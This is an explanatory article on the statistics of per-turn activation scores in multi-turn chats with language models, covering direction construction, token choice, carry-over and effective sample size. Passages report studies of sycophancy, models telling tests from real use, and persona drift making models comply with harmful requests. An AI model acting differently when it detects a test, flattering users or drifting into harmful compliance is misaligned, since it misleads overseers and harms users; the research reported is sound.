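# Statistics for turn-by-turn activation scores in multi-turn conversations with language models

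## From a conversation to a series of activation scores

As a language model processes a conversation, it computes large arrays of internal numbers called activations. To get turn-by-turn activation scores, a researcher records the activations at every turn (one user message plus the model's reply) and reduces them to a single number per turn. The researcher then studies the series of scores for drift, changes of mood, or a slide out of the model's usual persona. For example, in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a score for how "assistant-like" a chatbot was through conversations of up to 15 turns.

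A model computes each turn from all of the text before it, so ten scores from one conversation are not ten independent measurements. The simplest textbook formulas assume that they are, and the size of the resulting error depends partly on how the scores were produced.

### Residual stream, direction, score

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current chatbots are transformers, which keep a separate list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The vector goes through a series of processing steps called layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28, and its residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token. The vector at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

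A plot of 3,584 numbers against time is hard to interpret, so researchers usually reduce them to one number by choosing a direction, which is a fixed vector in the activation space that they take to represent a property such as "happy". To find it, they collect replies that show the property and replies that show its opposite, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the groups share, such as grammar, subject matter, and the model's general tendencies.

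Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built six directions this way for Llama-3.1-8B, among them empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. One prompt in each pair instructed the model to show the trait, and the other to show its opposite. The model answered 40 questions under every prompt, giving 400 replies per trait. A second model removed replies that didn't show the trait or its opposite as instructed, and the researchers took the difference of averages over the rest.

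Now write a(c,t) for the activation at turn t of conversation c, and v for the direction. The projection score is

s(c,t) = a(c,t)·v / ‖v‖

where the dot product a·v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

Suppose each token's activation has only two numbers, and the happy replies average (4, 1) and the sad ones (1, 5). Then v, the happy average minus the sad one, is (3, −4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, −1) has a dot product of 6 + 4 = 10 with v, and dividing by the length gives a score of 2. Karny and colleagues divide by the length a second time, which expresses the score in multiples of v, here 0.4. On this scale the average happy reply scores 0.32 and the average sad one −0.68, so this activation lies beyond the average happy reply, even though its score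 is close to zero. Zero has no special meaning here, so a single score means little without fixed reference points, though differences between scores are informative.

A direction can also be a poor measure of its trait. Karny and colleagues checked theirs with system prompts that asked for a trait at a strength from 1 to 10. For each of the six traits, a linear fit between requested strength and score explained at least 90% of the variation, and they chose to read the model at layer 11 based on the same check. The results were more uneven in simulated conversations. With an ordinary assistant persona, a message designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while a message designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A flat series of sycophancy scores could therefore mean either that the model's behavior is steady or that the direction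 is insensitive to changes in it.

### Where to read a turn

A turn holds dozens or hundreds of tokens, each with its own vector, so defining "the activation at turn t" requires choosing which tokens to use. Lu and colleagues averaged over all tokens of the reply. Other researchers used the first token of the reply, when the model has not yet produced any content. Karny and colleagues used the last token of the user's message because they reasoned that it comes right before the reply and therefore best captures the model's state as it responds. This score is also available before the reply is.

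The main reason to average token scores over a turn is to reduce noise. Suppose single-token scores vary around the turn's true level with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2. If they varied independently, the standard deviation of an average would be 2/√25 = 0.4 over 25 tokens and 0.2 over 100 tokens (own calculation). Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so averaging reduces noise by less than this, but longer replies still tend to give steadier averages.

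*SOMA* (2026), a paper on running long chats more efficiently, reports token counts per turn for four dialogue collections: open-ended chats, medical consultations, price negotiations and role-play. In all four, the counts drop after the early turns. If the replies also get shorter, later averages use fewer tokens, and the scores can fluctuate more towards the end of a conversation even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

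In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of tokens affects probes, which are small classifiers that predict from activations whether an answer is correct. On familiar data, probes using the reply average and the last reply token scored about the same, at 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new kinds of data, the reply average scored 0.27, the last reply token 0.20, and the last token before the reply 0.16. An average over all tokens, including earlier text, scored only 0.07. These results favour averaging over the reply alone, but they apply only loosely to contrast directions because the probes were trained classifiers.

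Averaging over tokens does not always give the lowest error. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the last token, a plain average of the last 64 tokens and a learned weighting of those 64. The last token had the lowest error with 100 labelled examples, and the learned weighting did with 10,000. The last token can also fail. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies directions that indicate whether a model is facing a test or real use. The last token worked for five models, but in the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from real use only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so the paper also reports an average over the prompt tokens.

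Averaging weakens a signal confined to a few tokens and strengthens one spread over many, which helps explain this mixed record. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged activations over increasingly wide windows of tokens and gave the averages to a tool that describes activations in words. For models trained to keep a secret word, the word appeared in the descriptions mostly at the start of the reply, and the tool recovered it less often as the window widened. In a second test, on detecting facts that a model had made up, any token of the invented passage worked about equally well, so detection improved as the window widened, until the window was longer than the passage.

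Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, applied the same idea to whole turns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers normally train it on single tokens. Der and colleagues gave it one vector per turn instead,

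x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ x_i

where the sum runs over the |T| tokens of turn T. That took them from 266 million tokens to about 1.58 million turn averages, or roughly 168 tokens per vector (own calculation). Their reasoning was that word-level detail changes from token to token and averages away, while topic and tone persist.

When a judge model was asked which of two feature lists described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten candidates, it was correct 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged features, against 95.0% with the best token-level features. Turn-averaging is probably a good choice for measuring a mood or a persona, but it is a bad choice for detecting one sharp remark in the middle of a long reply.

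A score taken at a single token on the border between message and reply, by contrast, involves no averaging, and the token is right next to what the user has just written. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found in *Don't Ask* that inserting one question moved the score at the first reply token by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. This score correlated only moderately with the average over the same reply (medians of 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the property). Two teams using the same conversations and the same direction could therefore plot visibly different series if one used the single token and the other used the average. A jump in a single-token series may only reflect a change of subject.

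### A display for users

Karny and colleagues display such a series in a panel beside their chat window. The panel shows one dot per turn for a chosen trait, with lines joining the dots, so that users can see whether the trait drifts steadily, oscillates or shifts abruptly. After every turn, the program also puts the flag "Behavioral Swing" on the trait whose score has changed most since the previous turn. Because one of the six traits will always have changed most, the flag appears even when the scores have only varied as they ordinarily do, and users cannot tell this ordinary variation from a larger change.

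The researchers tested the display on 246 people, who chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on the six traits. Some saw no display, some saw a fixed picture computed from the system prompt, and some saw the live version. Ratings were 0.36 standard deviations closer to the activation scores with either display than with none, and 0.32 standard deviations closer with the live version than with the fixed one.

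The trial measured the accuracy of participants' ratings against the activation scores, so it shows that people who see the scores agree with them more. This is a weaker result than showing that they judge the chatbot better. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, but its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, although they grant that the replies read as supportive, and the error could just as well be in the direction used to compute the empathy score.

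### A hundred conversations of ten turns

If we score every reply in 100 ten-turn conversations with the same model along a happy-minus-sad direction, we get a table of 1,000 scores, the same shape as the data Martorell and Bianchi collected for each of their models. The numbers here are invented. They are on a scale where all 1,000 scores together have a standard deviation of 1 and zero is the average score of some reference set of replies.

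| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | … | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | … | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.0 | … | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | … | −1.3 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | … | 0.3 |

Each row is one conversation's trajectory, and each column contains the scores at one turn position. Researchers mostly want four things from a table like this. The first is the average level, such as whether the model is happier here than in the reference set. The second is the trend over turns, such as whether scores fall as conversations go on. The third is the association with another measure, such as the model's own rating of its mood or a judge's rating of its replies. The fourth is the turn at which the scores change, such as when conversation 3 went from slightly happy to clearly sad.

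If the 1,000 scores average 0.12, the standard error helps show whether the underlying average differs from zero or this batch of conversations just happened to be slightly cheerful. The standard error is the typical amount by which the average would vary if the study were repeated with fresh conversations. For n independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 1 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.032, so 0.12 is almost four standard errors from zero, which looks decisive. With n = 100, the standard error is 0.10, so 0.12 is just over one standard error from zero, a difference that often occurs by chance (own calculation).

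The right n depends on whether the scores are independent. Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. The scores in the table are not independent, because anyone who has seen the −0.7 at the first turn of conversation 2 will correctly guess a low score for the second turn. In the extreme case where all ten turns in each conversation had the same score, nine of them would add no information and n would be exactly 100.

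A mistake here makes the result look too precise and also raises the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports an effect when none exists. Researchers conventionally hold this rate at 5%, which in practice means reporting an effect only when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. The rate is 5% only if the standard error is right. If the standard error is too small, chance results pass this threshold more often, and nothing in the printed output shows the problem.

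The unit of analysis is what a researcher counts as one observation. It should match what the researcher sampled, meaning the items that entered the study separately, so that any one of them could have turned out differently without affecting the rest. In their trial, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 246 people to displays, and each person contributed one error figure per comparison, so each comparison clearly has 246 observations. The unit is less clear in the conversations they simulated to test whether scores change more under a role-playing persona than under the assistant persona. The average change per message was 0.25 for the role-playing persona and 0.23 for the assistant, with p = .025 (a gap at least this large would appear in 2.5% of such studies if the personas did not differ). The test assumed equivalent distributions "across traits, turns, and messages", which suggests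 that every change counted as an observation. Ten batches of twelve messages would then supply at least 120 observations per persona from only ten conversations.

The data collector started 100 conversations, which produced the 1,000 turns in the example table. Is the sample size n 1,000, 100, or something in between?

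## Why turns in one conversation give similar scores

For an average over all the turns, the effective sample size is between 100 and 1,000, depending on how alike the scores within a conversation are. It also matters why they are alike. The same series of ten low happiness scores could arise because something gloomy in the first message still affects every reply, or only because the user sent ten gloomy messages.

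### Only text carries over

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it processes text, stay fixed while people chat with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as a memory-less function, which turns a prompt into an answer and retains nothing between calls. For the tenth reply, the chat program supplies the whole conversation again, from the first message on. The same holds for activations. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out, the activation at token i depends only on the text up to that point:

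h(i) = f(x₁, …, xᵢ)

The function f is the same in every conversation. Chat programs often store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but these are computed from the same text and add no information. When the program draws the next token at random from the model's probabilities, that token becomes part of the text, so the randomness affects the scores only through the text. Two conversations with identical text therefore have identical scores, apart from rounding.

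Activations retain a lot of information about the text a model has read. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts give different sets of activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from them. But a projection score is a single number per turn, so the proof doesn't settle how much the first message still affects the tenth score.

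Most models do not seem to hold on to a choice they never wrote down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. They then asked about each number in a separate trial. If a model had settled on a number, its probabilities of answering yes would add up to 1 over the ten questions. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. A few came close to 1, but one of these, a version of GPT-4o, reached 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and only 0.08 with twenty, so its result with ten was probably a coincidence. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that has only the public transcript cannot stay consistent with one fixed secret word while the transcript leaves that word open.

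So if a "mood" lasts from turn to turn, the model must compute it afresh each time from what is on the page.

### Four sources of similarity

Turns in one conversation give similar scores partly because each turn's input includes the earlier conversation. The input at turn 10 contains all of the input at turn 9, which makes up nine tenths of the text if turns are equally long (own calculation). An angry opening message therefore stays in the input and can affect every later reply.

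Turns in a conversation also share a user and usually a topic. A conversation about a bereavement would probably score low on happiness throughout, even if the model received each message without the earlier ones.

The model's own replies are a third source of similarity, because models tend to continue as they began. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code using one data-plotting method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its earlier code into the new code, where it caused a bug. When the earlier reply was deleted, the model wrote the new code correctly.

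Finally, successive user messages resemble one another. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that only 19% of follow-up messages in a commercial chat collection, and 21% in the public research collection PRISM, added a new dimension to the user's request. Users also react to what they read, so a gloomy reply can prompt a gloomy message, which can make the next reply gloomy too.

Any one of these four causes makes turns less than independent, which invalidates a standard error that treats each turn as an independent observation. The causes differ in how to interpret the similar scores. Only the re-read context and the model's replies involve carry-over, an effect of earlier text on later scores. A fixed topic or a repetitive user produces similar scores without carry-over.

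### A running average

Carry-over by itself can produce very high correlations, and it takes almost no machinery. Suppose each turn t contributes a number e(t), independent of all the others and with the same variance σ², and the score is the average of the contributions so far:

s(t) = [e(1) + … + e(t)] / t

The variance of s(t) is σ²/t. The next score contains the same t contributions, each now divided by t + 1, so the covariance of the two scores is σ²/(t + 1). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

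corr[s(t), s(t+1)] = √( t / (t + 1) )

which is 0.71 for turns 1 and 2 and 0.95 for turns 9 and 10 (own calculation). These are correlations across conversations: those that score high at turn 9 nearly all score high at turn 10. Even turns 1 and 10 correlate at √(1/10), or 0.32.

The trajectories look meaningful even though the contributions are pure noise. If the first turn contributes 3 and the next four contribute nothing, the scores are 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.6. The scores fall only because the first turn's contribution is averaged over a longer text, but on a plot the decline looks like a gradual change in the model.

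Real transformers do mix weighted averages of earlier tokens' vectors into the current one, a step called attention, but the weights depend on the content and need not be equal. Researchers can still test the equal-weight model's predictions. The standard deviation between conversations at turn 10 should be about a third of that at turn 1, and the correlation between neighbouring turns should climb towards 1. If the latest turn always gets half the weight instead, so that s(t+1) = ½s(t) + ½e(t+1), the correlation between neighbouring turns settles at 0.5. Neither version requires any internal state beyond the text.

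### Persistence from token to token

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, reconstructed a token's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 preceding tokens, this accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Even 500 unrelated vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions would account for about 14% (own calculation), so most of the 80% comes from relationships between the activations. The correlations also changed with the token's position in the text, as they do in the running-average model.

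Scores persist longer along some directions than others. A preliminary experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, used 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. It measured each direction's timescale, the number of tokens after which the score's correlation with its earlier self drops below a set threshold. The 90th percentile was one token for random directions and 17 tokens for directions chosen to be as persistent as possible. About 31 slow directions, meaning those with long timescales, accounted for some 80% of all the persistence beyond the random level. Random mixtures of these 31 were also slow, with a median timescale of 25 tokens, so the persistence belongs to a small region of the activation space and not just to a few individually selected directions.

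Shuffling the tokens within each document cut the timescale from 17 tokens to 1. The slow directions therefore depend on word order, not just on which words a document contains. But shuffling also breaks up runs of related words, so the drop doesn't prove that the model is tracking meaning. In these documents, the slow directions mostly followed register, subject area, formatting and the templates of scraped web pages.

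The experiment covers one layer of one model on web text, with no conversations. Seventeen tokens is also much shorter than a typical turn. The timescales leave out any level that lasts for a whole document, because the calculation first subtracts each document's average, and that level may well account for most of the similarity between turn scores. But in conversations too, two directions read from the same chats can differ greatly in persistence, so a correlation measured for "happy" is no guide to the one for "sycophantic".

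### The Assistant Axis conversations

The conversations that Lu and colleagues collected contain all four sources at once. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to simulate the users. The conversations covered four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers wrote five user personas for each domain, and Kimi K2 wrote 20 topics for each persona. That made 100 conversations per domain for every pairing of a studied model with a user model, each of up to 15 turns. The simulated user received one domain, persona and topic for the whole conversation, so the turns shared a topic and a user by design.

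The direction was the model's average activation when answering as itself, minus its average when playing characters such as a ghost or a bard, so high scores mean "assistant-like". In coding conversations, the scores drifted only slightly and stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they fell much lower for all three models and all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in conversations about writing help, and Llama drifted most in philosophical ones.

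Lu and colleagues averaged the scores at each turn over the conversations that had reached it, dropping turns with fewer than ten, so the set of conversations behind these trajectories can change from turn to turn. Suppose 50 conversations score 1 at every turn and 50 score 0, and the first group all end after turn 8. The average falls from 0.5 to 0 at turn 9, although no conversation's score has changed (own calculation). The simulated users could end a conversation only as a last resort. The researchers' later analysis uses 15,000 user messages per model, against 18,000 if every conversation had run to 15 turns (own calculation), so some probably did end early. The problem looks modest here, but it could be serious with real users, who can leave at any time. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* avoids it by taking only conversations with at least five user messages and following them through their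 first five turns.

Lu and colleagues then turned each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and used linear regression to predict the score of the reply. The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the score, depending on the model, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply's score. The researchers concluded that the score depends most strongly on the latest message and less on the previous score, though they noted that the message itself depends on the conversation.

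That may be true, but the two figures don't establish it. Consider a series with no carry-over at all. Let the score have a variance of 1, of which the latest message supplies 0.65, the middle of the reported range, and an unrelated remainder supplies 0.35. Let the message effects correlate at 0.5 from one turn to the next, since users stay on topic. The change in score then has a variance of 2 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.5) + 2 × 0.35 = 1.35. Its covariance with the latest message effect is 0.65 − 0.325 = 0.325, so

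R² = 0.325² / (0.65 × 1.35) ≈ 0.12

Taking differences was enough to lower R² from 0.65 to 0.12, because each difference includes the remainders from both turns and removes whatever the two messages have in common.

One might reply that this supports the researchers, since a series without carry-over reproduces their result. The trouble is that a series with a great deal of persistence reproduces it as well:

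| | No carry-over | Persistent remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of message effects between turns | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Correlation of the remainder between turns | 0 | 0.9 |
| R² for the score | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| R² for the change in score | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Weight on the previous score, φ | 0 | 0.46 |

(All figures are own calculations.) The last row comes from a regression that would test the matter much more directly:

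s(t) = a + b·m(t) + φ·s(t−1) + error

where m(t) is the embedding of the latest message. If the previous score adds nothing once the message is known, φ is zero.

Even in this regression, φ can be positive without any carry-over, because a conversation may have some lasting quality that the embeddings miss and the previous score acts as a proxy for it. The high R² for the level may also partly reflect the conversation's domain, which never changes, rather than the latest message in particular. For example, a message about a failing unit test identifies the whole conversation as coding help, and coding conversations score high throughout, which could account for some of the 53% to 77%. One could check this by predicting the score at turn 10 from the message at turn 3. If that works nearly as well, the latest message has little special influence.

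A single conversation in the same paper does support the researchers' interpretation, because it shows that later messages can sometimes override an early one. Its opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the score began far from the assistant's range. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought the score back, although the opening message was still in the context. In half of the reruns, Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport.

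### Do refusals follow refusals?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, set out to measure carry-over in replies as well as in activations. They took six sets of questions designed to draw out factual errors, refusals or sycophancy, and ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each set with each of three open models. They marked every reply as showing the behavior or not, and added two probabilities:

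trace = P(present | present last time) + P(absent | absent last time)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. In a stationary series, where proportions and correlations stay the same over turns, the sum minus 1 equals the correlation between neighbouring marks. The sum averaged 1.31. It was highest for the two sets on refusal (1.57 and 1.59) and lowest for the two on factual errors (1.13 and 1.12).

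However, the researchers had sorted the questions so that each closely resembled the one before. This sorting alone could produce a trace as high as the refusal result. Suppose a model judges each question without regard to the history and refuses half of them. If the sorting leads it to treat neighbouring questions the same way 80% of the time, the trace is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 (own calculation).

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average fell to about 1.06. They take this to mean that carry-over needs a coherent topic. But shuffling leaves the earlier replies in the context and removes the resemblance between questions, so we would also expect the average to fall if resemblance had produced most of the effect.

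They did run a better test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used only 200 questions, so the same question came up repeatedly, sometimes after a reply that showed the behavior and sometimes after one that did not. The two probabilities they report add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with an average of 1.10, and the sums for the refusal sets are 1.17 and 1.05 (own calculation). The comparison with the main result is rough because that result averages over three models, but it suggests that history has a real but fairly small effect, and that most of the strong persistence of refusals came from asking similar questions in a row.

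Earlier text in a conversation does affect the replies. The models always chose the most probable next token, so their replies didn't vary by chance. Yet for between 9% and 33% of repeated questions, depending on the set, Llama showed the behavior in one conversation and not in another, which only the earlier text can explain. This doesn't mean that earlier text makes replies more alike, since it can also make them less alike.

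The previous turn had the most influence on a turn's score. The turns two and three back had a much smaller but still positive influence, which looks more like the half-weight version of the averaging model than the equal-weight one. The sorting of the questions confounds this result too, because questions further apart in the sequence are also less similar.

The paper's title comes from its second measure, the angle between the average activation with the behavior and the average without it, both taken at the first token of each answer. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, wider angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap" that keeps the model in its current behavior, though they grant that they have not shown causation.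 Their shuffled data count against the idea, because shuffling removed most of the persistence but left the angles almost unchanged (for Llama on one refusal set, 67 degrees before and 69 after). A wide angle means that the activations clearly separate refusing from complying, but a model can still move easily between the two.

### Replaying, deleting and branching

Since an activation depends only on the text, an experimenter can change one part of the text, keep the rest, and measure the effect. This is possible in few other fields that study long series of measurements on one subject; a psychologist, for example, cannot rerun an interview with the third answer removed.

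In a replayed conversation, the researcher feeds a fixed script to a model that did not write it. Every model receives the same text at every turn, so two models' trajectories cannot differ because one model drew friendlier messages from its users. Replays on directions for factuality, discussed again under trends, use this design. A looser version fixes only the user's messages and lets the model write new replies. These replies can still influence later turns, and the user's messages may not quite fit them. Lu and colleagues used this version to test a method that adjusts the activations as the model runs to keep the assistant score from falling below a set value, and they found that the mismatch did not disrupt the conversations much.

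Researchers can test how earlier text affects a later turn by deleting it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues compared replies written with the full history against replies written with four reduced versions: the model's earlier replies replaced by a placeholder, each of those replies cut to a one-sentence summary, only the last exchange, and no history at all. The last exchange alone was often enough to maintain reply quality, and 36.4% of user messages needed no history. Removing all the history made the replies clearly worse. The study measured quality, not activations, and an equally good reply can have a quite different tone, so the results don't show that activation scores would also hold steady. The same reduced histories could be used to test scores. A researcher would keep the final message and reply word for word, remove the model's earlier replies, and score the final reply again. The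 change in score is the contribution of those earlier replies.

Deleting text also shortens the context, which may by itself shift the score. Swapping the earlier turns for turns of the same length from another conversation avoids this. Lu and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind for a different purpose. They produced 2,750 first turns by combining 275 roles with 10 questions, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. Because the requests were identical, differences in how often the models complied must come from the earlier text. The second reply was harmful more often when the first turn had moved further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

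Branching continues one shared beginning, or prefix, in several ways. Rerunning the continuation 20 times shows how strongly the prefix determines the later scores. If the averages for different prefixes have a standard deviation of 1, and the branches of each prefix have a standard deviation of 0.3 around their own average, the prefix accounts for 1/(1 + 0.09), or 92%, of the variance (own calculation).

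The researcher can also make the branches differ at one turn only. Suppose one branch has an upsetting message at turn 5 and the other a neutral one, the later user messages are identical, and the scores at turn 5 differ by 2. The way the gap closes depends on the kind of carry-over (own calculation):

| Gap between branches at turn | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
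| Half the weight on the latest turn | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Running average of all turns | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Both branches share the same topic, so a lasting topic cannot produce any of these gaps. Running the pair twice separates the two kinds of carry-over. In the first run, the later replies are scripted and identical in both branches, so any remaining gap comes from turn 5 still being in the context. In the second, the model writes its own replies, so the gap also includes the effect of one gloomy reply on the next.

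## Autocorrelation and the effective number of observations

Branching requires access to the model. A researcher who has only a table of scores can still measure how similar the scores are across turns and use that to calculate the effective number of independent observations.

### Two kinds of dependence

The lag-k autocorrelation is the correlation between a score and the score k turns later:

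r(k) = corr[s(t), s(t+k)]

Using one autocorrelation per lag assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelation at each lag stay the same throughout the conversation. The equal-weight running average isn't stationary, because its lag-1 autocorrelation rises from turn to turn.

The simplest stationary model with carry-over is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

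s(t) = μ + r·[s(t−1) − μ] + e(t)

Here μ is the long-run level and e(t) is new noise, independent from turn to turn. Each score keeps a fraction r of the previous score's distance from μ. If r is 0.5 and a score is 2 above μ, the next three scores will on average be 1, 0.5 and 0.25 above it. The autocorrelation at lag k is therefore r^k. The running average that gives half the weight to the latest turn is an AR(1) series with r = 0.5.

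Carry-over of this kind fades as turns get further apart, but the similarity that comes from a fixed topic doesn't. Psychologists who survey people's mood daily face the same problem, since some people are gloomier than others and a bad day can affect the next day's mood. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, give each person a lasting level and model the daily deviations from it as AR(1). They call the carry-over "inertia" and report that it typically ranges from 0 to 0.6 in psychological research.

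The same model for conversations is

s(c,t) = μ + u(c) + a(c,t)

where u(c) is the lasting offset of conversation c and a(c,t) is an AR(1) series around zero. If the offsets supply a share w of the total variance, two scores k turns apart correlate at

r(k) = w + (1 − w)·r^k

With 40% of the variance between conversations and carry-over of 0.5, neighbouring turns correlate at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. A series with no offsets and carry-over of 0.7 has the same lag-1 value, but the two soon part (own calculation):

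| Turns apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 40%, carry-over 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| No offset, carry-over 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

So a researcher can't tell from a lag-1 correlation alone which kind of dependence produced it. These correlations are computed across conversations. A researcher who first subtracts each conversation's own average removes the offset, and so estimates 0.5 instead of 0.70 from the same table. Both numbers are legitimate, but one can't be substituted for the other in the formulas below.

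### How much the example table is worth

The effective number of observations is the number of independent scores that would give an average the same precision. To find it, add up the covariances of all pairs of scores. Among n turns there are n − k pairs at distance k, and each pair counts twice, so an AR(1) series with variance σ² gives

Var(average) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r^k]

with the sum running from k = 1 to n − 1. Independent scores would give σ²/n, so the effective number is n divided by the bracket. In a long series the bracket approaches 1 + 2(r + r² + …), which equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). This gives the usual formula:

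n_eff ≈ n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

For ten turns and r = 0.5, the formula gives 3.3, while the exact sum gives 3.8 (own calculation). The formula is too low because it assumes that every turn has infinitely many neighbours on both sides, when turns 1 and 10 have neighbours on only one. For a single turn, it gives a third of an observation instead of one. At 100 turns, the two results are 33.3 and 33.8, and the difference is negligible.

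Now return to the table of 100 conversations with ten turns each, a total variance of 1, and the mix of offset and carry-over just described. The average of one conversation has a variance of

0.4 + 0.6/3.8 ≈ 0.556

Averaging over turns shrinks the carry-over part but not the offset. Dividing the variance of a conversation's average by 100 conversations gives 0.00556, the same as about 180 independent scores would give. The standard error is 0.075, so the average of 0.12 is 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about two. With 1,000 independent scores, it would be almost four standard errors from zero.

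The same arithmetic is useful before collecting any data (own calculation):

| Conversations | Turns each | Scores | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 180 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 207 | 0.070 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 360 | 0.053 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.058 |

Doubling the number of conversations lowers the standard error by 29%, compared with 7% for doubling the number of turns per conversation. Infinitely long conversations would raise the effective number only to 100/0.4 = 250, because there would still be 100 offsets. Two hundred conversations of five turns would exceed that limit with the same total of 1,000 scores, but they couldn't show what happens at turn 10.

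Putting the overall lag-1 value of 0.70 into the usual formula can overstate the effective number of observations. The result for ten turns is 176, which is nearly right only by coincidence, but for 20 turns it is 353, well above the limit of 250. The formula is meant for dependence that fades over time, so it counts later turns as new information about an offset that they only repeat.

The effective number of observations also depends on what is being estimated. In the average change from turn 1 to turn 10, each conversation's offset cancels, and the standard error is 0.109. Treating the scores at the two turns as unrelated samples would give 0.141 (own calculation), so ignoring the dependence here makes the result look less precise than it is.

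### Correlations between two series

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the happiness score tracks the model's own rating of its mood. This calls for a different formula. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace it to a 1935 paper by the statistician Maurice Bartlett. For two AR(1) series with lag-1 autocorrelations r_x and r_y, it is

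n_eff = n(1 − r_x·r_y)/(1 + r_x·r_y)

The formula uses the product of the two autocorrelations because a correlation adds up products of deviations. If both series happen to be high at turn 4, that coincidence carries into turn 5 only if both persist. With autocorrelations of 0.5 in each, ten turns count as 6.0 independent observations, or 6.3 by the exact sum. If the ratings have no autocorrelation, all ten turns count, however persistent the happiness score is (own calculation). *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) applies the formula for an average to correlations, which gives too few effective observations when carry-over from turn to turn is the only dependence.

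Lasting offsets raise the autocorrelation at every lag, so the product should include them too. If both measures have the example table's mix of offset and carry-over, its 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 290 independent observations for estimating the correlation, compared with 180 for estimating the average (own calculation).

Afyouni and colleagues use brain scans to show how much autocorrelation can matter. They correlated activity in one region of one person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's brain. The recordings were unrelated, so a test at the 5% level should give about six significant correlations. Without correction, 40 were significant. With their correction, which allows for autocorrelation within each series and for correlation between the series at different lags, three were. The same check is easy to run on conversations by pairing the scores from one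 with the ratings from another.

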